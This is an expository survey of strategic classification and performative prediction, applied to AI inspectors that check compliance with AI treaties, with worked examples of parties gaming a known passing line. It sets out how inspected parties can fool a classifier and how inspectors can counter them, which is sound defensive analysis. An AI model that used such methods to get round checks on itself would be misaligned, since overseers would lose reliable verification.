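# Strategic Classification and Performative Prediction as Models of Gaming a Known Inspector

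## The inspector, the inspected party and the two models

Strategic classification and performative prediction are related branches of machine-learning theory. Most machine learning assumes that a model will be used on cases like those it was trained on. Both branches study situations where using the model makes that assumption fail. In strategic classification, people or firms who know how a model judges them change the information it receives about them, as far as their resources allow, to get a better result. Performative prediction is broader and covers every case in which using a model changes the data it then receives, for whatever reason.

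The usual examples are loan applicants, students and spammers. In a newer but similar case, several researchers have proposed that an AI system should check whether a state or company is keeping to an agreement. A state or company that accepts such a check will probably know a good deal about the system.

### AI inspectors

An AI inspector is a model that reads a party's records and returns a verdict on whether the party broke agreed rules. The term also covers the person or institution that deploys the model, because they choose what it looks for and how strict it is.

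Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments verify a ban on certain kinds of AI research. One is an AI that screens all the code at the organisations most able to break the ban, and perhaps their experiment logs and research documents too. It might report only findings that bear on compliance, such as the presence of a novel training algorithm in a piece of code, so that human inspectors never see the surrounding trade secrets. Scher notes that outsiders would have to verify that the right review happens every time it should. The reviewing AI would also have to be competent, not sabotage the verification, and resist jailbreaking, in which someone uses a cleverly written input to steer it off its task.

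Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, also describe an "Inspector", though mostly as a tool that an AI developer would run on its own systems. Its input is everything relevant to whether a system complies with a regulation such as the EU's AI Act. If the system complies, the Inspector need not output anything. If not, it must at least identify the offending item, such as a dataset, and the provision it breaches. Marino and Lane treat wrongly finding a system compliant as worse than wrongly finding it noncompliant, and they warn that part of the input may come from untrusted sources. A footnote discusses an arrangement closer to a treaty, in which a regulator or an outside auditor runs the Inspector and may by design see less.

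An AI inspector appeals to states because it could protect their secrets. In Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor that reads all of one side's data and reports to both, and the data then disappear from the auditor's servers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that an AI system both sides trust could verify complicated claims without leaking secrets, but only if AI technology developed favourably.

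The most detailed design comes from nuclear arms control. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) propose a neural network that uses neutron counts to judge whether an object is a real warhead. A neutron source sets off fission in the uranium, the resulting neutrons pass through a plastic plate whose randomly filled holes blur the warhead's shape, and a grid of detectors counts the neutrons that come out. The fakes included a warhead with its uranium diluted to 49% uranium-235 and one with 4 kg of uranium missing. The work was done entirely in computer simulation, so nobody yet knows how the network would perform with real detectors or against a state trying to fool it.

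### How well a party can know its inspector

An inspected party knows its inspector best when the inspector is a model and the party has its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The party can then run its own copy, test a draft of its records on it, and keep editing until the copy passes the draft, so the real inspector receives only the final version.

Under some of the proposals, the inspected party could know the model. In the scheme of Lyu and colleagues, the inspected and inspecting states jointly train and seal the network, which implies that the inspected state knows what is inside. The post *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes an open-source language model, which anyone can download, running in a trusted execution environment (hardware that shields a computation from tampering and prying). There it carries out mutually agreed commands on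 private data. The post also notes that how hard the other side is expected to try to exploit the model varies between settings.

Older warhead checks relied on "information barriers", automated systems that process secret measurements and display only a yes or a no. Lyu and colleagues object that each side has to trust that the other has not hidden a back door in them. Letting a state look inside the model reduces what it must take on trust, but also gives it more information it could use to cheat.

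A party may instead know only the rule, which sets what the inspector measures and how much is enough, and not have the model itself. Or it may know only past verdicts and have to guess the rule from them. This is a handicap for a party with three verdicts, but less so for a hundred firms that share theirs. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) do not consider secrecy a robust defence, because information about a classifier may leak and outsiders can often learn the classifier from its outcomes. They therefore assume the worst case for the inspector, in which the party knows the rule completely.

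### The game

Hardt and colleagues open with the example of a school that might want to use the number of books in a household in admissions, because it correlates strongly with a child's success at school. Parents who find out can buy an attic full of unread books. Hardt and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which they paraphrase as "If a measure becomes the public's goal, it is no longer a good measure." A designer also needs to know how much worse the measure becomes and whether a different rule would hold up better, which the law doesn't cover. To study these questions, they set up a game between two players, Jury (the inspector) and Contestant (the inspected party).

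Each party has features x, the measured facts or records on which the verdict rests, and a true status h(x), which is +1 for compliant and −1 for not. The game then runs in this order:

1. The inspector publishes a rule f, which assigns +1 (pass) or −1 (fail) to every possible set of features.
2. The party sees f and may change its features from x to some other y, at a cost c(x, y). The function c is the cost function.
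3. The inspector applies f to whatever features it now finds.

The party's payoff is the verdict minus the cost, f(y) − c(x, y). Passing instead of failing is worth 2, because the verdict is +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail. A party that already passes stays where it is. A party that fails finds the lowest-cost set of features that would pass and moves there if the cost is strictly below 2; otherwise it stays. Hardt and colleagues write the features that result from this best response as Δ(x).

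The inspector's payoff is the probability that it judges a party correctly, meaning that f(Δ(x)) equals h(x). A party's true status depends on its original features x, so nothing it does in step 2 can make it compliant. Parties in this game can therefore engage in gaming, which is changing features to pass without changing the conduct they are meant to reveal, but not in improvement, which is changing the conduct itself. Hardt and colleagues describe gaming as a use of methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules". A state that doctors its logs is plainly dishonest, but in the model this matters only through the cost, which may include the risk of exposure.

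Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds to it. The Stackelberg equilibrium is the inspector's best published rule, given that every party will best-respond to it. Hardt and colleagues call the accuracy of that rule the strategic maximum, and a classifier is strategy-robust if its accuracy after the parties respond comes close to it. They also study a harder version in which the inspector does not know h and has only a sample of parties labeled with their true status. They prove that for a broad class of cost functions the inspector can still get arbitrarily close to the strategic maximum. In both versions, the inspector cannot investigate a suspicious record after publishing f, whereas the older theory of inspection games is about when to investigate.

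The game had predecessors in research on spam filters and intrusion detection. By 2004, researchers in those fields were modelling learning against an opponent as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Hardt and colleagues find this a poor fit, because a good student and a good college both gain when the college admits the student. Inspection is similar, because a compliant state and its inspector both want the state to pass. In 2011, Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer introduced the Stackelberg order of moves. Hardt and colleagues describe that work as defining the equilibrium on a particular sample and concentrating on linear classifiers with squared distance as the cost. *Strategic Classification* defines the equilibrium on the whole population the sample comes from, so Hardt and colleagues had to prove that a rule learned from the sample also works on parties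 outside it.

### A worked example

Suppose an inspector reduces each party's records to a compliance score from 0 to 100 and passes every party at or above a cutoff. Half the parties comply, and their honest scores are spread evenly from 50 to 90. The other half violate the rules, and their honest scores are spread evenly from 20 to 50. If nobody games, a cutoff of 50 separates the two groups perfectly.

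Now suppose the parties know the line. Passing is worth 10 to each of them, and each point a party adds to its score through cosmetic changes, such as tidier logs or a reworded research plan, costs it 1. A party will raise its score to the line if it is less than 10 points short, and won't change it if it is further away. This is the game of Hardt and colleagues in different units, since a prize of 10 at a cost of 1 per point produces the same behaviour as a prize of 2 at a cost of 0.2 per point.

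With the line at 50, no compliant party has to do anything. A violator at 45 spends 5 to win 10 and passes. A violator at 41 spends 9 and still comes out ahead by 1. A violator at 35 would have to spend 15 to win 10, so it stays put and fails. All the violators between 40 and 50 therefore pass, and they make up a third of violators because they cover 10 points of a 30-point range. The inspector's accuracy falls from 100% to about 83%, because it correctly judges all of the compliant half but only two thirds of the other half.

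### The distribution map

The scores the inspector receives depend on where the inspector draws the line. Once the line at 50 becomes known, two thirds of the violators are still spread evenly between 20 and 40, but the third who would honestly have scored between 40 and 50 now score exactly 50. Had the inspector drawn the line at 40 instead, the violators between 30 and 40 would have moved up to exactly 40 and those above 40 would have stayed where they were, so two thirds of violators would have passed.

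Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, a paper that first appeared in 2020, made this dependence the central object of a theory. They write θ for the parameters of a model (in the example, just the line) and D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes that appears once someone deploys that model. The function that takes θ to D(θ) is the distribution map. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data its own deployment produces:

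PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where Z is a party's features together with its true outcome and ℓ is the loss, a number for how wrong the model is about that party. The θ appears twice, once in the model and once in the data, and this defeats the standard theory of learning, which minimises loss over data that hold still. The model with the lowest performative risk is performatively optimal.

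Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. When the inspector publishes a rule with parameters θ, each party best-responds by showing features Δ(x) while keeping its true status h(x), and D(θ) is the distribution of these pairs. If the loss is 1 for each wrong verdict and 0 for each right one, the performative risk is the share of parties the inspector misjudges. This share is 1 minus the inspector's payoff in the game, so the performatively optimal rule is the inspector's Stackelberg choice. In the example, the performative risk is one sixth when the line is at 50.

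The wider theory does not need a cost function, or even the premise that parties respond rationally. Perdomo and colleagues instead assume a limit on how far the data can shift when the model changes a little, and from that they work out when repeated retraining settles down. The theory also allows outcomes to change. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. An inspector could have effects of this kind if a strict rule led some violators to start complying or some compliant parties to leave the agreement, and Hardt and colleagues' game allows for neither. The drawback is that D(·) may be any function, and Perdomo and colleagues generally take it to be unknown to whoever deploys the model. An inspector who has only ever used a line at 50 has seen D(50) and must guess how parties would respond to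 any other line.

### Assumptions behind the example

The example works out neatly because the inspector knows that a point costs exactly 1. Hardt and colleagues also give the inspector the cost function, even in the version where it knows little else. If a point actually costs 0.5, parties close gaps of up to 20, and two thirds of violators, rather than one third, pass at a line of 50. An inspector would find it hard to justify any particular cost figure for a state that can use its own AI systems to rewrite its logs.

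The models also assume that the inspected parties are many and small. A statement such as "a third of violators pass" describes a population, and learning a rule from a sample requires one too. Arms control seldom involves that many parties. According to Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, 61 of 99 verification mechanisms in a set of 31 agreements belong to two-party agreements, and in 58 of those 61 the parties inspect each other. With a single inspected state, the spread of scores can at best represent the inspector's uncertainty about where that state falls. A large party also doesn't have to wait for the rule before responding to it. In the warhead scheme, the inspected state helps train the model, so it can influence the rule while it is being made.

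Everyone in the example plays once, but real inspections recur, and a state may hold back in one year to learn something it can use in the next. Perdomo and colleagues allow for repeated deployment, but they assume that the map from models to data stays fixed over time, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same data. This assumption fails if the inspected party gets better at gaming.

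The models also assume that someone eventually finds out who was compliant. Otherwise the inspector could neither learn a rule from past cases nor notice how many violators were getting through. The nuclear record is mixed on this point. States declare their own nuclear material and inspectors check the declarations. Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the earlier system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. Those programmes all came to light or ended before they produced a weapon, but the truth came late. Until then, an inspector learning from past verdicts would have counted those states as compliant.

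## Working out what a party can change and what it costs

The worked example assumes that each point a party adds to its score costs it 1. No treaty or regulation supplies such a figure. A real inspector reads many kinds of record, and for each kind someone has to work out whether the party can alter it and at what cost.

An AI developer's staff draft its research plans, name its experiments and choose what its logs keep, so they can change any of these records in an afternoon. Other records depend on physical facts. Training a large model draws a lot of power, and a firm that wants its data centre's meter to show less has to train less, find power elsewhere or tamper with the meter. Outsiders such as the electricity company or the chip supplier hold other records, and the firm would need an accomplice to change those.

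Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) argue in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* that people can manipulate most behaviours at some cost. They object to the common shortcut of using only records that look hard to fake, because it treats every feature as either impossible or free to change. Features that are free to change do have to be dropped, because if they carry any weight, a party can move them far enough to get the result it wants. Facts that parties declare about themselves are nearly free to change. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which a new census question about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey, to look poorer.

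### Four kinds of cost function

Setting the cost function c(x, y) separately for every pair of records would take far too many numbers, since a thousand possible records make almost a million pairs. Theorists therefore assume that the function has a simple form.

A linear cost puts a fixed price on each unit of each feature:

c(x, y) = max{0, a₁(y₁ − x₁) + a₂(y₂ − x₂) + …}

If a firm's engineers need two hours to rewrite an experiment log and five to reword a research plan, then ten logs and two plans take 30 hours. The price of 1 per point in the worked example is a linear cost with one feature. With several features, the formula gives a party that lets one record get worse a credit towards improving another, though engineers don't usually recover hours that way.

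A separable cost has the form c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}, where c₂ is the price of the destination and c₁ is a credit for what the party already has. For example, if a full set of safety certificates costs a state 300 and the certificates it already holds are worth a credit of 150, it pays 150 for the rest. Linear costs are a special case. Separability implies that parties can be ranked, so if one state can reach some target at lower cost than another, it can reach every target at the same or lower cost. This ranking is false if one state has clean code and messy power records and the other has the reverse. The assumption is still useful because Hardt and colleagues' learning algorithm relies on it.

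A metric cost is a distance, so making no change costs nothing, a change costs the same in both directions, and a detour never costs less than the direct route. If a state hands over source code for screening, the number of lines it would have to alter is a cost of this kind. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2020) gives an example in which a party gains a fixed value for passing and incurs a cost equal to the straight-line distance between its true and reported features. Symmetry fits physical records poorly, because a firm can switch off an undeclared computing cluster in a day but may need months to build one.

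The last kind is a general cost function, which has no required shape. It is needed when records have to agree with each other. A firm can lower the figures in its own electricity log at almost no cost, but the log then contradicts the electricity company's bill, and changing both costs much more than changing the log alone. A list of costs for single records can't capture this.

Chen and colleagues also consider a party that can move its features anywhere within a distance δ of the truth, without assuming a particular cost function. A spammer can reword an email only so much before it stops advertising anything, and a firm can edit a log only so much before the firm's own researchers can no longer use it to repeat the experiment.

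### Moves that change the conduct

In the model of Hardt and colleagues, parties can only game the rule. An inspector also wants to encourage improvement, because the best result of an inspection is a violator that starts complying. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan worked out when a published rule can get people to put in real effort, as an exam can get students to study.

The designer of such a rule has to know which features go with which kind of move, and past records don't show this. Suppose that firms with large compliance departments have broken the rules less often. Compliance staff may catch violations early, in which case a rule that rewards large departments will improve conduct. Or firms that already meant to comply may hire more compliance staff, in which case the rule will only make departments larger. The data look the same in both cases. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz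 Hardt argued that a designer who wants to encourage improvement therefore has to solve a problem of cause and effect. An inspector could try to solve it by running an experiment or by studying firms that had to expand their departments for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

Suppose a violator in the worked example can also comply, at a cost of 8, which would raise its honest score to 60. With the line at 50, a violator at 45 games, because that costs only 5. A violator at 35 would have to pay 15 to game, so it complies instead. About 27% of violators score above 42 and game, and the rest comply. With the line at 60, every violator is at least 10 points short, so gaming is never worth the cost and all of them comply. If compliance costs 12, no violator complies under any line, because passing is worth only 10.

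*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) analyses a richer version of this choice, in which a person facing a threshold can manipulate, improve or do nothing. Improvement costs more than manipulation but tends to raise the score further, and the size of the rise is random in both cases. The paper finds three patterns. When improvement has a low cost, people far below the threshold do nothing, those somewhat closer improve, and those just under it manipulate, because a small and uncertain boost will probably be enough for them. When the cost is moderate, a second band of people further down also manipulates, because improvement costs them too much. When the cost is high, everyone who acts manipulates. Which pattern applies depends only on what the two actions cost and how well they work, not on where the threshold is set.

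Alhanouti and Naghizadeh compare a firm that ignores these responses with one that plans for them. Under a fairly long list of assumptions about the score distributions, the firm that plans ahead sets a higher threshold. Fewer unqualified people then pass by manipulation, more qualified people have to manipulate to pass, and where the cost of improving is low enough, more people of both kinds improve. The firm only wants to maximise its own utility, so the improvement is a by-product. An inspector of states should be more cautious about expecting it. A state that breaks an agreement restricting AI research probably does so because the research is worth a great deal to it. This is the case where compliance costs 12 and the prize is 10.

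### A wrong price

If we leave improvement aside, an inspector who believes that each point costs 1 has good reason to set the passing line at 60. Every violator is at least 10 points short of it, so none of them gains by climbing, while every compliant party between 50 and 60 is less than 10 short and will climb to the line. If the inspector is right about the cost, it judges everyone correctly. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, make the general point that an inspector who can predict the responses exactly loses no accuracy to gaming, at least for costs that depend on distance. They think that assuming exact prediction removes the main difficulty behind Goodhart's law, because in real policy the trouble comes from not knowing how people will respond.

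If the inspector assumes a point costs 1 but it really costs 0.5, a party can profitably climb almost 20 points, so all the violators above 40 pass, which is a third of violators. If a point really costs 2, a party will climb less than 5 points. No violator passes, but compliant parties between 50 and 55 won't find it worthwhile to reach the line, so the inspector refuses 12.5% of the compliant. Both estimates are wrong by a factor of two, but the inspector misjudges one party in six in the first case and one in sixteen in the second. A party will climb up to the prize divided by the price, so a given proportional error matters most when the price is low.

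An inspector that knows the cost of reaching every record will still set the threshold wrong if it misjudges how much passing is worth to the party. Both values determine how far a party will go. It will raise its score by up to 20 points if passing is worth 20 and each point costs 1, and by the same amount if passing is worth 10 and each point costs 0.5.

### Learning from responses

An inspector that doesn't know what it costs parties to change their features can publish a rule, watch how they respond and adjust the rule. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the inspector knows neither the parties' honest features nor their costs, which can differ from party to party. In each round the inspector publishes a rule that scores records by a weighted sum, and then a party arrives. A violator shifts its features to suit the rule,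 while a compliant party reports them as they are. The inspector sees only the reported features and afterwards learns whether the party was compliant.

The algorithm learns how to adjust the weights without estimating any costs. Each round, it changes the weights slightly in a random direction and observes the loss. Over many rounds, it can use these observations to find which direction reduces the loss. When a compliant party arrives, the inspector can calculate that direction exactly, because the party's features would have been the same under any rule.

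Dong and colleagues measure success by Stackelberg regret, the inspector's total loss minus the total loss under the best single rule in hindsight, given that the parties would have responded differently to that rule. They prove that expected regret over n rounds with d features grows no faster than √d · n^(3/4) when violators make up a steady share of the parties, and no faster than √n when all the parties are compliant. In the first case, the bound on average regret per round shrinks like 1/n^(1/4), so the inspector needs sixteen times as many rounds to halve it. That is feasible for a lender with a million applicants, but an inspector who judges one state once a year would have to wait sixteen years for the first halving.

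For their proof, Dong and colleagues also require a cost that more than doubles when the change doubles, such as squared distance. Each party's gain in this model is its score, so a higher score is always better. If the cost were plain distance, a party would either gain nothing by moving or gain more the further it moved, and in the second case it would have no best response. This difficulty doesn't arise when an inspector only passes or fails parties, because a party gains nothing by scoring above the passing line. It returns if the agreement rewards a higher score with, for example, fewer visits.

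Chen and colleagues show why regret has to allow for changed responses. They construct a case with two rules, where the first gets 20% of verdicts wrong once parties have responded to it and the second gets 25% wrong. If the inspector uses the first rule and tests the second on the records it has collected, the second gets only 5% wrong, because the parties shaped those records to beat the first. The inspector will want to switch, but the error will rise to 25% once parties respond to the second rule. Chen and colleagues prove that in this case any sequence of rules with low regret measured on the collected records has high Stackelberg regret, which counts the changed responses, and the reverse.

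Their own algorithm uses the limit δ on how far a party can move, which they assume the inspector knows. Suppose that in the worked example no party can add more than 10 points, and a party shows a score of exactly 50 when the line is at 50. Its honest score was then between 40 and 50, so it could not have passed any line above 60. The inspector can therefore learn from one record what would have happened under many rules it never used. Regret under this algorithm grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, times a factor that depends on how finely the parties' responses divide up the set of possible rules. This rate is better than Dong and colleagues' because the inspector knows δ, though it is for a different measure of loss.

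Both methods depend on the inspector learning the truth about each party soon after judging it, but nuclear inspectors often learned it years later. Dong and colleagues also assume that compliant parties never adjust their records. They prefer this assumption because it rules out a spam filter that works only if honest senders doctor their emails too. But in the worked example with the line at 60, a quarter of compliant parties have to adjust their records.

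### Getting one chance

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld study an inspector who must commit to one rule and can't experiment. Their examples are financial regulation, where repeated deployment may be too costly, and environmental conservation, where a single bad round could do great harm. Both problems apply to a treaty on dangerous AI research.

*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* proves that designing the best rule for a guessed cost can fail badly, even when the guess is nearly right. For any two cost functions in the family it studies that weight the features differently, however slightly, there is a population of parties for which each cost has a perfect rule. Yet a rule that is perfect under one cost can do no better than chance, or worse, under the other. That population is a worst case, but a slightly wrong cost can also greatly reduce accuracy in an ordinary population,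 where compliant and violating parties form two round clouds of points. The loss grows quickly with the number of features.

Most of the error in predicting how far parties will move comes from the features that cost least to change. Suppose passing is worth 10. If a feature costs 5 per unit and the inspector thinks it costs 4.9, it expects parties to move 2.04 units when they move 2. If a feature costs 0.1 per unit and the inspector thinks it costs 0.2, it expects 50 units when they move 100. Both cost estimates are off by 0.1. This matters for an inspector that reads text, since rewording is the lowest-cost change a party can make and near-zero costs are hard to measure.

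Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose that the inspector specify a set of costs it considers plausible and choose the rule with the best worst-case result over that set. They give algorithms for finding this rule, which puts little weight on any feature that is easy to change under some cost in the set. The worst-case guarantee still holds if the true cost later changes but stays within the set.

In the worked example, an inspector might know only that a point costs between 0.5 and 2. The line that minimizes the worst-case error is then about 63.6. If a point costs 0.5, about 21% of violators pass, and if it costs 2, the inspector refuses about 21% of compliant parties. Either way it misjudges 10.7% of all parties, compared with 16.7% in the worst case for a line at 60. But if a point costs 1, a line at 60 would have judged every party correctly, while the line at 63.6 refuses about 9% of compliant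 parties. This error grows as the range of possible costs widens, so even a rough measurement of costs is useful.

### The experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tried to measure the cost of changing behaviour directly, in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to what it recorded. They modelled the app on digital credit, popular loans for which lenders score borrowers by their phone use. Borrowers had already begun to learn which habits raised their credit limits.

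The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), a later version of the paper, describes the procedure. Participants were adults in Nairobi with smartphones, and each week the app gave each of them a random assignment. In control weeks they got 50 Kenyan shillings for doing nothing special, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks the app paid for one particular behaviour, for example 3 shillings for each text message sent after 6pm, up to 1,000 shillings (about ten US dollars). The researchers drew the rate at random, and sometimes it was negative, so people lost money for doing more. The more a behaviour changed for a given payment, the less it cost to manipulate.

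Making a call was about 14 times as costly as sending a text, on a scale where cost rises with the square of the change. Receiving a call cost more than twice as much as making one, presumably because it takes somebody else's cooperation. In the 2020 version, Björkegren and colleagues report that complicated measures, such as how much a person's talk time varies, were harder to manipulate than simple averages. The most costly measure to change was the share of time a person spent near the research centre's office, at hundreds of billions on a scale where a text costs 0.03. The figure must be that high because hardly anyone responded.

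They then built two kinds of rule for predicting traits such as income or intelligence-test score from a person's phone use. One was an ordinary statistical model. The other, the strategy-robust rule, used the measured prices to put less weight on behaviour that was cheap to fake. In the test weeks the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone it classified as, for example, a high earner. Some participants saw only that offer. Others also saw the formula in plain words, with the amount subtracted for every ten texts or added for every ten calls, and sliders that showed what they would earn for different behaviour. Nobody who had seen a formula later got the undisclosed version of the same challenge.

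According to the 2020 version, disclosure cut the predictive performance of the ordinary rules by 23% on average and that of the strategy-robust rules by about 8%. This is better evidence than a simulation because the participants were responding to real money, so the researchers didn't have to assume how they would respond. The experiment also shows that even a rough model of costs is useful. The cost function behind the robust rules set all the interactions between behaviours to zero, so that faking two at once cost exactly the sum of faking each.

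Surveys might be a cheaper way to estimate these costs. When the researchers asked people how they would respond to hypothetical payments, the answers implied that calls were only 1.4 times as costly to change as texts, compared with 14 times in people's actual behaviour. Even so, the rule built on the answers is predicted to lose little accuracy when disclosed. For income, the model in the 2026 appendix predicts that disclosure raises the typical error from $3.57 to $3.88 for the ordinary rule, from $3.58 to $3.64 for the survey-based rule and from $3.58 to $3.59 for the experiment-based rule. For intelligence, it predicts almost no loss from disclosure under any of the rules. These are predictions from a fitted model of behaviour, not measured results, but they suggest that getting the order of costs roughly right brings most of the benefit.

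The method requires paying different people different, randomly chosen amounts for each behaviour in the rule. It does not seem to need repeated observations of each person. When Björkegren and colleagues used only one observation per person, the estimated prices were nearly identical to their original estimates, with a correlation of 0.9987. They can also estimate prices when people have already adapted to a rule, but the result then depends more heavily on the model being right.

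### Parties that do not best-respond

The analysis so far assumes that a party works out its best move and makes it. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) replaces that assumption with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and treat small chances as bigger than they are.

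A rule designed for rational parties can then go wrong in two ways. Lv and colleagues call the first over-defence, where the inspector raises the line against gaming that never happens and refuses parties that deserved to pass. Their simulations assume that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. If the parties in the worked example weigh costs that way, they will climb only about 4.4 points for a prize of 10. With the line at 60, the inspector then refuses about 14% of compliant parties, even though it knows the true cost of climbing. The second is under-defence. Parties overestimate their chances, or fear rejection so much that they go further than a rational party would, and violators get past a line that should have stopped them.

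On six datasets, a classifier trained for rational parties lost between 5 and 8 percentage points of accuracy when the parties had these biases. The classifier that Lv and colleagues trained to expect the biases was much more accurate in that case, scoring 81.5% against 72.4% on the Adult dataset. When the parties were rational, it did slightly better than the other classifier on three datasets and slightly worse on three. But the researchers simulated the parties' responses rather than observing people, and they used the same psychological theory that they had built into their classifier, so its higher accuracy with biased parties is unsurprising.

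An inspector may not need a theory of some of these biases. A party that counts every cost at 2.25 times its size behaves like one whose costs are 2.25 times as high, so an inspector who measures costs from behaviour, as in Kenya, will pick up the difference without knowing the reason for it. Ministries and companies may not share the biases of individuals, because they have lawyers and accountants to do the sums. But the office that prepares the records may not know what the research division did, and then the party isn't optimising anything.

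### Prices for firms and states

An inspector could estimate how much time or money a competent party would need to make some changes, without observing the inspected party or relying on its cooperation. It could give engineers the true logs of a forbidden project and time how long they take to produce a version that passes. It could run the same test with an AI system, and would need to repeat it as such systems get better at rewriting documents. Physical changes have market prices, so the inspector can estimate the cost of building a second data centre or buying chips through a middleman.

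In principle, a regulator with several hundred similar firms could run a version of the Kenyan experiment by randomly varying how much each kind of record counts towards a lighter inspection schedule and seeing which records change. Firms would object to unequal treatment, and Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld note that this kind of exploration can be unrealistic or unethical. A survey avoids the problem, but firms may not answer truthfully. People in Nairobi had no reason to lie about how many texts they would send for a few shillings, whereas a firm has a strong reason to say that its logs are hard to alter. The inspector would do better to ask former employees or auditors.

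For states there is no equivalent, because a treaty with two or three parties gives the inspector too few to compare.

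## Setting the passing line for parties that know it

In the worked example, the inspector judges every party correctly with a line at 60, as long as a point really costs 1. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that if costs are separable and the inspector knows them, it can find a nearly optimal rule from a sample of past cases, and that this rule always amounts to a single passing line.

### Why one number is enough

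A pass is worth 2 to a failing party, so it will change its record only if the change costs less than 2. Under a separable cost, moving from record x to record y costs c₂(y) − c₁(x). Because c₁(x) doesn't depend on the new record, the party will choose the accepted record with the lowest c₂(y).

If s is that price, the party passes exactly when s − c₁(x) is below 2, that is, when its credit c₁(x) is above s − 2. The rule affects who passes only through s.

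Suppose a treaty body accepts either a full set of safety certificates, which costs 300 to assemble, or a shorter set of test reports, which costs 120, and passing is worth 100 to a state. Every state that has to change its file will choose the test reports, so a state passes if its existing documents earn it a credit above 20 against that cost. The treaty body would pass exactly the same states if it accepted any file with a price of at least 120. An inspector can therefore consider only rules of this form without doing worse, and it only has to choose the minimum price, s.

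With linear costs, this means that the inspector should weight each record in proportion to how long it takes to change. In the earlier example, where a log took two hours to rewrite and a research plan five, a plan should count two and a half times as much as a log. If the inspector gave plans more weight than that because they predict compliance well, parties would spend all their hours on plans, where each hour would raise their score the most. The inspector should use the data on who complied only to decide how high to set the line.

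### Calculating the line

To choose s, the inspector needs the functions c₁ and c₂ and a sample of m parties, with each party's honest records and true status. The algorithm of Hardt and colleagues then has four steps:

1. For each party in the sample, work out its credit, c₁(x).
2. Find the strictest line that this party would still reach, which is the highest price of any record between c₁(x) and c₁(x) + 2. These prices are the candidates for s, along with an infinite price that nobody can pay.
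3. For each candidate, predict that a party passes if its credit is at least s − 2, and count the parties in the sample for which the prediction disagrees with the true status.
4. Publish the candidate with the fewest disagreements.

The inspector doesn't have to try any other line, because the count changes only when the line moves out of reach of some party in the sample.

In the worked example, each candidate is a line 10 points above one sampled party's score. Suppose the lowest score among compliant parties in the sample is 50.4. A line at 60.4 makes no mistakes on the sample, so the inspector publishes it. In the whole population, the inspector then refuses the 1% of compliant parties that score between 50 and 50.4. A larger sample would usually shrink that error.

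Hardt and colleagues also prove how large a sample is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's accuracy comes within ε of the strategic maximum, the best that any rule could achieve, if

2√(ln(m + 1)/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8m)) ≤ ε/8.

The formula gives about 400,000 parties for a 95% chance of coming within 10 percentage points, which is many more than necessary. The inspector is searching for only one number, so it can use a sharper standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a sample is likely to differ from its population. That gives the same guarantee with about 3,500 parties. A tax authority has that many cases, but an inspector of states does not, because there are only about 200 states in the world.

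The sample must also contain the parties' records from before anyone adapted them. An inspector could collect these before it announces that it will judge parties by them. If it is too late for that, it has to infer the original records from the reported ones. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a method by Hanrui Zhang and Vincent Conitzer that replaces each reported record with the worst honest record it could have come from. In the worked example, the inspector would treat a reported 60 as a 50.

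### Compliance rules that are hard to learn

Some classifications take too much computation to learn, even when a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify the pattern. Hardt and colleagues show that their algorithm still runs quickly in these cases, which they call surprising.

Suppose a treaty bans a kind of research that shows up only as an intricate combination of chip use, hiring and publications. If parties could not change their records in response to the inspector's rule, an accurate inspector would have to discover that combination. When they can, any two parties with the same credit can produce the same records, so they get the same verdict under any rule. The inspector only needs to know what share of parties at each level of credit are violators, which it can find by counting.

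This guarantee covers one treaty rule at a time. If an inspector reuses its file of past cases to enforce more rules, the chance that at least one passing line is badly wrong grows with each added rule. Hardt and colleagues prove a stronger version that covers a whole class of rules. It needs a larger sample when the class is more varied, but the class doesn't have to be easy to compute with.

Both versions guarantee only accuracy close to the strategic maximum, which may itself be low. If half of the parties at every level of credit are violators, the strategic maximum is 50%, which an inspector can reach by passing everyone. No algorithm can do better with the same records, so the inspector would need records where the difficulty of producing them depends more on compliance.

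### Costs that are not separable

A firm may have more than one way to change what an inspector sees. It could rewrite its logs, or it could move the forbidden work to a subsidiary and leave the logs alone. Each method has its own cost function, and the firm uses whichever method costs less. Hardt and colleagues extend their algorithm to this case, where the firm's cost is the minimum of several separable cost functions. The inspector sets one line for each cost function and passes only the records that clear every line.

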